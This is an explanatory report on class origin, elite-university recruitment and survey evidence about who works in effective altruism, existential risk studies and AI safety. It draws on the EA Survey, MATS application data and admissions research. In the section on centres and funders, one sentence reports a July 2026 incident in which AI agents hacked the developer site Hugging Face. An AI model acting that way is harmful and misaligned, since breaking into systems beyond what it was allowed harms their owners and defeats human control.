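# Class, elite universities and overlapping forms of exclusion in AI safety and existential risk work

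## What class means, and who works on existential risk

Existential risk studies is research on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. Both fields get many of their people and much of their money from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. People in these fields come disproportionately from highly ranked universities, and most are white men. It is unclear how much class has to do with this, and there is little direct evidence.

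People within the field have raised the matter. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies up to 2020, call the community "overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied, and English speaking" and place it at a few wealthy universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. They include social class among the ways its researchers have been alike. Their description is informed, but they give no figures, and it needs checking against numbers. They also take sides in the field's disputes. Both belong to its newest school, and Torres has published an attack on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) lists the field's diversity among its open questions and gives no definitive answer.

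### Centres, laboratories and funders

Beard and Torres date the field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its mission as studying humanity's big-picture questions, including the worst dangers. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, noting in its closing statement that AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and other academic centres now pursue topics that once had an insecure place in one philosophy department.

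Oxford still has the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which advises governments and institutions on advanced AI. At Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, is one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. These organisations are small. The institute's *Academic staff* page lists 27 people across all its centres, so a handful of appointments can change the makeup of the staff.

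AI safety is bigger and more scattered. Some people work on it in government institutes or at the companies that build AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face.

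Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts its AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds university work. In March 2025 it recommended a grant of about $5.4 million over four years for a technical programme at the Oxford initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025).

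### Where effective altruism overlaps with this work

The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and the early effective altruism movement raised money mostly to fight global poverty. It later took up farm animal welfare and the far future. Many members who focused on the far future chose AI because they thought that few people worked on it and that extra effort would go further there than on, say, climate change. They brought money and recruits to the existing institutes and helped found new ones. Beard and Torres estimated that, around 2020, a large portion of existential risk scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

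In 2026 the overlap is still plain among the funders and conveners. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it funds a lot of the movement's infrastructure, but that many of its staff come from outside the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, runs a summit for leaders on existential risk.

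The debate about who attended that summit also suggests where the overlap stops. Fifty-nine attendees answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026, and commenters disagreed about whom they represented. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing the outlook of effective altruism and two office hubs close to it, and guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organiser replied that the description was fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter listed groups that fit it badly, including MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how multiple AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. Someone else pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and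 would be unlikely to attend.

These are clusters of opinion, and nobody in the exchange counted how many people belong to each. A researcher at Anthropic may well have arrived through an effective altruism group and since moved away from it. The boundaries of existential risk studies are similarly blurred. The newest school drew people from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy, and a 2018 paper from the Cambridge centre had an ecologist, a geneticist and a cosmologist among its authors.

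Much of the data on people who work on existential risk comes from effective altruists, a group that only partly overlaps with them. A survey of effective altruists will include someone who gives to malaria charities and has no interest in AI, but will miss an engineer on a laboratory's safety team who never joined the movement.

### Class origin, and a hard case

Class origin means the economic and educational position of the family a person grew up in. Researchers usually measure it by the parents' occupation, education or income.

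An AI researcher whose parents were cleaners may now earn a very high salary, hold a doctorate from a famous university and work at a well-known laboratory. She is rich by current income and elite by education and prestige, but her class origin remains working class. A survey with questions only about salary and university would group her with colleagues whose parents were surgeons. Similarly, a surgeon's son living on a student stipend would look poor on any measure of income, despite his class origin.

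The university someone attended is a proxy for their class origin. It may track class origin fairly well across a large group and still be misleading about a particular person.

The definition covers only where she started, and it takes evidence to know whether her origin still affects her at work. She may have no family savings to fall back on if a contract ends, or she may send money home. Or, after fifteen years in the profession, she may no longer differ from the surgeon's son in any way that matters.

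The parents can be hard to classify too. Suppose they were engineers before they emigrated, then cleaned offices because no employer in the new country recognised their degrees. The family is working class by occupation but not by education, and a study that records only one will misdescribe it. The daughter may have grown up short of money in a home where everyone assumed she would get a doctorate.

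### Three kinds of capital

Income alone is not enough to describe that house. The usual vocabulary comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who distinguishes economic, cultural and social capital in *The Forms of Capital* (1986). He had started by asking why children from different classes do so unequally well at school. He rejected the common-sense answer, natural aptitude, and also the economists' answer, which counted the money families spent on schooling but left out the cultural capital they passed on at home.

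Economic capital is money and property. A graduate uses her parents' economic capital if they pay her rent for three months while she studies AI safety without a wage.

Cultural capital is valued knowledge, manners and credentials. Some of it is personal, such as a student's ability, learned at family dinners, to disagree with an expert without giving offence. Some takes the form of objects, such as books and instruments, and some is official, such as a degree. The personal kind takes years to acquire and, unlike money, can't be transferred quickly. Children of educated families start acquiring it earliest, and because they do so through ordinary family life, hardly anyone notices the process and others mistake the result for talent.

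Official credentials can also create a lasting division between people who barely differ. Bourdieu's example is the French competitive examination, in which the last candidate to pass and the first to fail may be almost equal, yet only one of them receives a lasting title. Any very selective programme could have the same effect on the people just above and just below its cutoff.

Social capital means useful connections. How much a person has depends on how many people they can call on and what resources those people have. For example, a reference from a former supervisor whom the hiring team knows and trusts is worth more than five from strangers.

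Each kind of capital can be turned into another with effort. Money buys free time, free time allows a longer education, and education brings acquaintances who later hear of jobs. Bourdieu held that economic capital is at the root of the other two kinds, but also that they have effects money does not explain. His second claim is easier to accept than his first. The emigrant engineers had little money but a good deal of cultural capital to pass on, which a study of family income would miss.

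Bourdieu wrote about class societies in general, starting with schools, so applying his terms to AI safety is an inference. They suggest where there might be an advantage, but not how large it is.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

In an invented example, a fellowship takes 100 people, 10 of whom had parents in manual or routine jobs. If 30% of adults the same age had such parents, the group is under-represented, because its share of the fellowship is smaller than its share of a stated comparison population. Showing this requires only two reliable percentages, but the size of the gap depends on which population is used for comparison. If the group makes up only 12% of computer science graduates, most of the gap had opened before anyone at the fellowship read an application.

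Under-representation is a fact about shares, and it has several possible causes.

Exclusion at entry occurs when selectors or requirements keep out people who want to join and could do the work, for reasons that have little to do with the work. It can be unintentional. A difference in acceptance rates between equally able applicants of different class origins would be good evidence of it. An experiment would be better still, with selectors scoring applications that differ only in signs of class, such as the school or the hobbies. But it is hard to agree on what the work requires and which applicants are equally able. For example, a programme that asks for references from researchers favours people who have met researchers, but a reference may also give accurate information about how well a person does research.

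Members of a group can also enter a field but be marginalised within it, meaning they have less say, support or security than others. Headcounts don't measure this. Researchers would have to compare current members' pay, contract length, authorship, promotion and influence over what gets studied, controlling for experience and type of role. They would also have to trace people who left, because a survey of current members misses those with the strongest reason to complain.

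Another possible cause is self-selection, where people who know of the work and could get in prefer something else. They may want to be doctors, or think existential risk is overblown. This would leave a gap in the figures even if recruitment were fair. But circumstances can shape preferences. Beard and Torres write that many marginalised people "do not have the luxury of engaging in armchair speculation" about the far future, and someone who stays away because she cannot afford a risky year is making a different kind of choice from someone who finds the subject dull.

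Interviews with people who heard of the work and never applied would help to separate the two, but changing the conditions would help more. If a programme raises its stipend and more people from poorer families apply, at least some of the earlier reluctance was about money. If applications don't rise, either the stipend was not the obstacle or these people want to do other things.

### The usual route in

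All four can affect people at different points on their way into the field. A typical newcomer passes through five stages: hearing about the work, joining a student group or course, doing a fellowship, taking a first job and securing a long-term position.

A friend, a podcast or a lecture may be enough for someone to hear of the field. The next step is a student group, if their university has one, or a course from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact, which has offered AI safety training since 2022.

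A fellowship is a short research placement under a mentor, and terms vary. MATS, one of the best known, offered a ten-week programme for autumn 2026 with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and provided a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS (2026). Companies have begun to run their own fellowships, and OpenAI announced a pilot from September 2026 to February 2027.

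Applying for a fellowship can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a single MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding assessment and 3 on a work test. MATS also required two references. yeedrag put the acceptance rate at around 5 to 8% and did not get a place. This is one applicant's record, and later applications take less time because, by yeedrag's account, most fellowships ask similar questions and polished answers can be reused.

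After the fellowship, people take a first job, often at a nonprofit or a laboratory. One respondent to the leaders' survey complained that most existing fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs" and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people. A first job may not lead to a lasting post. The Oxford programme's grant runs for four years, and the Future of Humanity Institute's last staff lost their contracts when the institute was nearly two decades old.

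Many people skip stages. A laboratory may hire a senior engineer who has had no contact with student groups, and a professor may change topic. For those who go through every stage, small differences compound. If people from poorer families passed each of the five stages at 80% of the rate of everyone else, they would reach a lasting post at about 33% of the rate (0.8⁵), though no single stage would look very unfair. The result would be nearly the same if they passed one stage at a third of the rate and the other four at an equal rate.

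## What surveys show about who takes part

Most of the data on people close to AI safety and existential risk work come from the EA Survey, a questionnaire for effective altruists that first ran in 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it about every two years, and 2,078 people responded in 2024. Since effective altruism overlaps only partly with AI safety, the results are indirect evidence about the people who work in that field.

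### The EA Survey and its sample

Nobody has a list of effective altruists, so surveys can't sample them at random. Rethink Priorities put a link online and, in *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, encouraged responses from anyone who broadly identified with the movement or had any contact with it, "however loosely". Respondents could share the link, and one of them would win $1,000 to give to charity. The first survey team had the same problem. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* describes how the team worked out where to find effective altruists and tried to reach them there, which risked over-representing some groups and under-representing others.

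Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. The sample probably also misses most people who went to one meeting and never returned, or who left the movement unhappy.

Of those who gave their gender in 2024, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. On race, 75% were white, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% had two or more racial or ethnic identities. The median age was 31.

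Women make up about half of adults in nearly every country, so they are clearly under-represented. Racial representation is harder to judge because the respondents live in many countries, and there is no single population to compare the 75% with. Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 wave, reported that 39% lived in the United States, 16% in Britain and the rest in 58 other countries.

### Trends, and who leaves

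| Year | Men | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | – | 25 |
| 2015 | 73.8% | – | 26 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of men fell by about seven percentage points over the decade, but all of the fall came before 2018, and the share has fluctuated since. The typical respondent is also six years older, partly because many of the same people have stayed and partly because newcomers are joining later in life.

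The fall in the white share looks steadier, but it depends on how analysts count white respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* originally put the share at 75.9%, counting only people who ticked "white" alone. The later trend series, used in the table, has 81.5% for the same year. The 2024 share is almost the same as the first figure but more than six points below the second. The discrepancy is larger for 2017, for which Rethink Charity reported 78%, ten points below the trend series.

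The survey also shows a higher share of women among recent joiners than among people who joined long ago. Better recruitment of women could explain this, but so could women leaving faster than men while recruitment stayed the same. *EA Survey 2022* gives an example in which 50 men and 50 women join each year from 2018 to 2020, and 10 women and 5 men drop out each year. If every cohort (the people who joined in a given year) loses that many annually after its first year, a survey in 2020 would include 30 women and 40 men from the 2018 cohort, 40 women and 45 men from 2019, and 50 of each from 2020. Women would make up 43%, 47% and 50% of the three cohorts.

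To tell the two explanations apart, analysts can follow one cohort through successive surveys. If women leave faster, men should make up a larger share of people who joined in 2018 in the 2022 survey than in the 2020 survey. *EA Survey 2022* made this comparison and found no significant difference in dropout between men and women, and no consistent pattern by race. Recruitment is therefore the more likely explanation for the gender difference, though single cohorts are small enough that the comparison could miss a moderate difference in dropout.

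It is also hard to know who has left. The number of respondents fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. Of the 2022 respondents whom Rethink Priorities could have recognised by login or email address, roughly three-quarters did not reappear. Some had presumably left the movement, but others may have changed their email address or not wanted to fill in another questionnaire.

### Universities and missing answers

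In 2024, 1,652 respondents named at least one university they had attended. Almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. The most common were Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard. Rethink Priorities thinks this is at least partly because the movement does more outreach at such universities.

These percentages leave out the 426 people who named no university. Of the 1,652 who named one, about 496 (30%) had attended a top-25 university. If none of the 426 did, the share of the whole sample is 496 out of 2,078, or 24%. If all of them did, it is 922 out of 2,078, or 44%. The survey answers can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

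In the survey's 2019 wave, 94% of respondents had a degree or were studying for one. If the same was true in 2024, about 125 respondents had never started a degree, and the other 301 who named no university had skipped the question. That would lower the upper limit to about 38%. The true figure is probably closer to 30% than to either limit, unless people from famous universities were much more or much less willing to name them. These limits apply only to people who took the survey, not to effective altruists in general.

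The published figures can't show whether the movement is becoming more or less dependent on elite universities. *EA Survey 2022* gave the top-25 share as 18.4%, and the 2024 figure is almost 30%. That would be a remarkable rise in two years, so the two figures probably have different bases. Dividing by the whole sample would alone reduce the 2024 share to 24%. The 2022 figures are also odd. They put 38% of people at top-100 universities and 61.3% at universities outside the top 250, which leaves less than 1% for the 150 universities in between. The 61.3% may include people from unranked universities, or people who named none.

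Earlier waves don't help much either. Rethink Charity found in 2019 that 20% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 20, but that question covered only undergraduate study. A year later Rethink Priorities asked about any university attended, and the share from Oxford or Cambridge rose from 7.7% to 8.7%. People who went there only for a master's degree could account for the rise.

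### What the 2020 wave asked about class

The one direct measurement of class origin comes from 2020, when Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend university, and 17.2% said yes. The figure was 11.5% among those living in the United States and 20.5% among those in Britain.

By comparison, 33% of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college. On its face, people from such families are heavily under-represented among American effective altruists, but Rethink Priorities was cautious about that conclusion for three reasons. The number of first-generation students in the United States has been falling, so the right comparison today is probably below 33%. Some respondents living in America had studied elsewhere. The survey also draws heavily on elite universities, which have fewer first-generation students,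 with about 15% at Harvard.

The last point can't easily explain the whole gap, because 11.5% is lower than Harvard's own figure of 15%. A group that mixes Harvard graduates with graduates of ordinary universities should have a higher first-generation share than Harvard. Either effective altruism attracts people from educated families even among students at the same kind of university, or the figures measure slightly different things. Universities differ in whom they call first-generation, and some count students whose parents started a degree but never finished. These differences could account for the gap between 11.5% and 15%, but probably not the gap between 11.5% and 33%.

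There was no comparison figure for Britain. University attendance varies between countries and has changed greatly over time, so the higher British number does not show that the movement is more open there.

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how often money or unstable employment had been a major worry for them or their families during their childhood. A small minority answered "often" or "always". Without answers to the same question from the general population, it is unclear whether that minority is unusually small. The answers also partly reflect temperament, since an anxious child in a comfortable home may remember more worry than a calm child in a poor one.

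Neither question covers parents' occupations or actual family income, and the published demographic results for 2019, 2022 and 2024 contain nothing equivalent. One wave of data can't show whether first-generation members leave faster than others, which *EA Survey 2022* examined for women by following a cohort. After the 2024 results came out, a reader asked for questions about income and financial security, arguing that advice to take career risks may assume savings that many newcomers lack. The survey team agreed that these would be interesting to include.

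### Why university is a poor stand-in for class

University data can partly make up for the thin 2020 figures. If about 15% of Harvard students are first-generation, compared with about 33% across American higher education, a Harvard graduate is less likely than the average graduate to come from a family without degrees. But the university someone attended is a very poor basis for sorting people by family background.

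In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduates, 300 attended a top-25 university. First-generation students make up 15% of those 300 and 33% of the other 700. If someone assumed that the parents of top-25 graduates went to university and the parents of the others did not, they would be wrong about 45 people in the first group and 469 in the second. That is 514 errors in total, slightly more than the 500 expected from random guessing.

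People tend to think of the 45, such as the cleaners' daughter with a doctorate from a famous university, and more easily forget the 469. Most graduates of ordinary universities also have educated parents, so a field could recruit from many more universities and still take nearly everyone from professional families. It could also find more working-class recruits at the same few universities.

World rankings add their own errors. They favour large research universities, and rich American students may choose small liberal arts colleges that barely appear in them. In countries where most students attend the nearest public university, its rank isn't much of a guide to their family background. The 2024 question also covered every university a person had attended, so a one-year master's degree at Oxford on a scholarship counts the same as three undergraduate years there after private school.

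Asking people about their parents' education reveals more about class background than asking about their own, and it can be done on a large scale. *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (2022) surveyed 7,204 tenure-track academics in eight disciplines in the United States and found that they were up to 25 times more likely than the general population to have a parent with a doctorate. The rate was even higher at prestigious universities. Almost all these academics have doctorates themselves, so their own qualifications would have revealed very little of this. A similar pattern is plausible in AI safety, which hires many people with research degrees, but professors are a different group and any estimate of the effect's size would be a guess.

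### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

For people who actually do this work the samples are smaller, and the results depend heavily on where the researchers looked.

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that 84% were male, with about nine men for every woman, and that most were under 30. The company recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, so researchers who don't read the forum, including many in universities and government, were unlikely to see it. Some readers suspected that busy senior people had ignored the survey, although 18% of respondents said they were leading or helping to lead an organisation.

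*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a different group of 93 experts in AI safety and ethics, mainly people who had attended that year's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The researchers wrote to attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, then recruited others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93, 47% worked in North America, 44% in Europe and the remaining eight people elsewhere. About 68% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 71% worked or studied at universities.

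Only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry, so the sample largely misses the safety teams at AI companies. It also misses newcomers with no publications, and it includes AI ethics researchers who may have little interest in existential risk. Bo and colleagues were studying attitudes to research on human subjects, so they did not need detailed demographics. They asked about education, sector, country and experience, but not about gender, race, age or parents.

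The largest recent dataset comes from applications to MATS, the fellowship described earlier. MATS (2026) analysed applications from five cohorts while planning its autumn programme. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives gender counts for the last four. Women made up 24% of applicants who stated their gender in the seventh cohort and 31% in the tenth, which began in summer 2026.

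Across the four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met the mentors' standard, though MATS had to approximate that outcome from other records for the two older cohorts. Because the rates were similar, most of the gender gap among those who passed was already present among those who applied. The similar rates don't prove that selection was fair, since the women who applied may have been stronger or weaker on average than the men.

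Missing answers are a bigger problem here than in the EA Survey. For the tenth cohort, the gender table covers 1,373 of the 2,210 completed applications. Depending on the gender of the other 837 applicants, women could have been anywhere from 19% to 57% of the pool. The true figure is probably near 31%, but a rise of seven points over four cohorts is small compared with that range. MATS found the race data hard to interpret because the groups were small and many answers were missing.

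Its education figures are even less reliable. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states in its text that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown and the share with doctorates has shrunk modestly, but in its table the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share in the table rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then drops to 8% in the tenth, where the categories add up to only 75%. Until someone corrects the table, it can't show whether MATS is reaching people with fewer credentials.

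The data also covers only applicants, so it leaves out senior engineers whom laboratories hire directly, people who never heard of MATS, and people who started the form but didn't finish it. The last group may matter for class, since one application took yeedrag 22 hours. Applicants also differ from the people who supervise them. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about four men for every woman among its fellows and about twelve for every woman among its mentors.

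AI safety is not unusually male for its field. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers in general, and among the 502 who answered the gender question, 85% were men and 10% were women. MATS applicants are more evenly balanced by gender, although they are also applying for policy and governance places, which attract people from outside computer science. By contrast, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), which surveyed AI workers, had 482 women and 239 men among its respondents. That survey was about unequal treatment at work, and people who have experienced it had more reason to respond.

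*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* recorded age, gender, pronouns, sexual orientation, race and disability, but its demographic table omits class origin. No survey of AI safety researchers or fellows appears to have published figures on parents' education, parents' occupation or childhood income. MATS could fill part of this gap by adding one question about what applicants' parents did for a living. It already tracks applicants through selection by gender and race, so it could compare pass rates by class origin in the same way.

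## Elite universities as recruiting grounds and as evidence of ability

Almost 30% of the effective altruists who named a university in 2024 had attended one of the world's top 25. Some of that concentration is deliberate. For years, organisations that recruit students have put paid staff and grants into a short list of famous universities because they think promising people are easiest to find there. Employers and fellowships may also treat a famous university on an application as a sign of ability. An organisation can do either without the other, and recruiting at these universities is easier to defend than preferring their graduates once they apply.

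### How recruiters settled on a short list

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) at one point prioritised a list of "focus universities" when giving grants to student organisers. Around 2021 it replaced these grants with jobs. Under the Campus Specialist programme, CEA would employ people for at least two years to build the student group at one of the focus universities. In the United States it offered $66,900 to $80,000 to someone with no work experience. CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a centre with an office and full-time staff by 2024. Each centre would help eight or more people a year start careers on the world's most important problems.

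CEA argued that university is the last time most people seriously consider many different careers, and that very able students are unusually concentrated at a few universities. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, told CEA that "top universities may be the single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment".

The main evidence was a survey by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, of 217 people it expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist point of view. On average, they first encountered the movement's ideas at about college age. When they listed what had helped them most, they named local groups more often than anything else. By the survey's scoring, the student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact of all groups.

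That is a large share for four groups, but Open Philanthropy chose the 217 people, and a funder is more likely to know of people who came through groups it already knew. The survey also couldn't show what a group at a large state university would have achieved with the same attention.

CEA's account of Stanford suggests that a group's success depends on its organisers as well as its university. The Stanford group did well in 2015, but then people graduated and moved away, and for a few years it had one active member. The group ran some events in that time, but nobody new became deeply involved, even though Stanford's students were presumably just as able as before.

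CEA ended the programme in 2022 and referred organisers who wanted funding to two new Open Philanthropy fellowships (*CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*). In July 2024 it returned to the idea with a pilot that gave extra support to groups at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. When CEA announced the pilot that October, it described top universities as those whose graduates often become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. A university can meet that definition because its graduates gain influence, even if they are no more able than other people.

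Joris, who ran CEA's university team, acknowledged in a personal comment that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few institutions, but added that people in certain positions have outsized resources and the movement should try to reach them. Joris estimated that the team had spent about 20% of its time since May on the ten universities and at least 30% on programmes open to groups everywhere. CEA set targets for the pilot up to June 2027, though it is unclear whether the pilot is still running.

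### Recruitment in 2026

AI safety organisations still recruit at elite universities. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of most AI safety student groups to Kairos, a small organisation that tries to bring more people into the field. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives student organisers money and a mentor. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. By then Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and Kairos planned to do more to start new groups at "top universities".

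Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students who could found a group where none exists. The initiative counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its priority list is broader than CEA's ten and includes Duke and Johns Hopkins, but also Texas A&M, Ohio State, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Several others are small liberal arts colleges, such as Williams and Swarthmore, which are highly selective and expensive. The list includes no community colleges. A longer list therefore does not necessarily reach a wider range of families.

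Careers advice has tended to favour graduates too. When a reader asked about class, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, said that most of its advice is for people who have a degree or plan to get one, because it thinks it can help them most. It accepted that it might be unintentionally alienating working-class readers.

Two readers in that exchange had skipped the passages about status and top universities, with different results. One, who had started reading about these ideas while delivering food by bike, later found senior people willing to offer mentoring and jobs. The other applied for dream jobs, assuming their chances were similar to those of Ivy League graduates, and concluded that the name of the university does matter when neither candidate has experience.

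### The case for elite selection

In 2022 two contributors to the movement's online forum argued that elitism is sometimes justified. They defined it as a strong preference for hiring and funding people from top universities, companies and similar institutions. This preference makes sense only if a few people account for much of the impact, elite universities filter for ability, and finding able people in other ways is expensive.

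The two contributors thought the most talented people can be expected to achieve orders of magnitude more than the median person. Kairos makes a similar assumption and concentrates on the most promising participants, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR, its research training programme, and the top 30% in Pathfinder.

Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that anyone can identify these people at 20. Measured impact also mixes ability with opportunity, since someone whose project gets funded will achieve more than an equally able person whose project doesn't. And if a few people matter enormously, missing one of them means losing a great deal of impact, which is a reason to search widely.

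The claim about ability has good support when it comes to academic work. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues found in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* that scores on the SAT and ACT, the American admissions tests, predict first-year grades about four times as strongly as school grades do. The tests also did not underpredict how well students from less advantaged backgrounds would do. A university that admits mostly high scorers will therefore have many students who are good at academic work. It is less clear whether they are good at anything else, and the forum contributors themselves doubted that prestige selects for altruism, critical thinking or a willingness to take risks.

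Screening applicants takes a lot of time. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Reading each for 20 minutes would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and Kairos, which runs SPAR, has 12 staff. That workload makes it tempting to use admission to an elite university as a first filter.

Keeping only elite graduates can discard more good people than it keeps. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 applicants attended a top-25 university, and 20% of them would do excellent work, compared with 10% of the other 700. The elite graduates are twice as likely to be excellent, but they include only 60 of the excellent applicants, while the other group includes 70. A recruiter who can visit only one campus therefore has good reason to visit an elite one, but a recruiter who already has all 1,000 applications would lose more than half of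 the best people by considering only the elite graduates.

Participants in the forum debate also disagreed about when a famous university should count. The original contributors thought that favouring graduates of elite universities made sense for senior posts but was unhelpful for junior ones, where differences in competence matter less. A commenter argued the reverse, because internship applicants have done little that an employer can judge, so their university is more informative than it is for experienced people, who have a record. The commenter's argument is stronger, and it implies that people from poorer families will be most disadvantaged by their university before they have had a chance to show what they can do.

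### What elite admission selects for

The best evidence on class and elite admission comes from the United States. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, linked parents' tax returns to students' test scores, college attendance and later careers. They also had application records for 2.4 million students from several selective colleges. They focused on 12 "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford).

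They first compared students with the same test scores. Among those who scored 1510 on the SAT, at the 99th percentile, more than 30% of students from the richest 1% of families (incomes above $611,000) attended an Ivy-Plus college, compared with 10% of students from middle-class families (the 70th to 80th percentiles, with incomes of about $91,000 to $114,000). Nine in ten of these middle-class students did not attend one, which supports what Joris wrote about where talented people are.

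Averaged over all scores, students from the top 1% were 2.3 times as likely to attend as middle-class students. About 20% of the gap came from who applied, and 12% from who accepted an offer. The colleges' admissions decisions accounted for the remaining two-thirds. Among applicants with the same scores, those from the top 1% were 58% more likely to get in. Chetty and colleagues calculate that this advantage adds 114 such students to a typical class of 1,650.

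Chetty and colleagues traced the admissions advantage to three practices:

| Practice | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni | 46% |
| Higher ratings for non-academic qualities, such as activities and leadership | 31% |
| Recruitment of athletes | 24% |

The non-academic ratings are the most relevant to fellowships, which also judge people on more than test scores. Applicants from private schools with high admission rates had no better academic ratings than public school applicants with the same test scores, but their non-academic ratings were much higher. This is close to what Bourdieu meant by cultural capital. The private schools had presumably given their students more chances to take up the activities and learn the manner that impress admissions officers, or had described the students better.

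These advantages don't pick out people who later do well, so they can't be defended on that ground. After adjusting for the benefit of attending a better college, alumni children, athletes and applicants with high non-academic ratings did no better than comparable applicants, and sometimes did worse. Academic ratings did predict success, and applicants with high ones were 7.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to work at a prestigious firm, compared with an average of 22.4%.

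Graduates of these colleges do very well partly because they went there, so an employer can't credit their success to ability alone. To measure the effect of attending, the researchers compared applicants whom a college admitted from its waiting list with applicants whom it left there. Other Ivy-Plus colleges were no more likely to admit the first group than the second, so luck rather than ability probably separated them. In the published version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026), attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raises the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

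Some of this may come from better teaching. Bleemer and Rothstein (2026), in *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education*, show that the colleges high scorers attend spend far more on instruction. But some may come from employers liking the name. Chetty and colleagues define prestigious firms as those that employ more Ivy-Plus graduates than their pay would predict, so a firm that hires on reputation alone could count as prestigious. An AI safety organisation that cites the careers of Harvard graduates as a reason to prefer them may partly be observing other employers' preferences.

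The results may not fully apply to AI safety. They cover Americans who mostly started college between 2010 and 2015, leave out almost all international students, and measure high earnings and prestigious jobs rather than good safety research. Elite colleges also differ in how much family income matters. At MIT, students with the same test scores attended at similar rates whatever their parents earned, and public universities such as Berkeley gave rich applicants no advantage in admission. An MIT degree is therefore a better sign of academic ability than most Ivy League degrees, but it still partly reflects class, because children from richer families score much higher on the tests.

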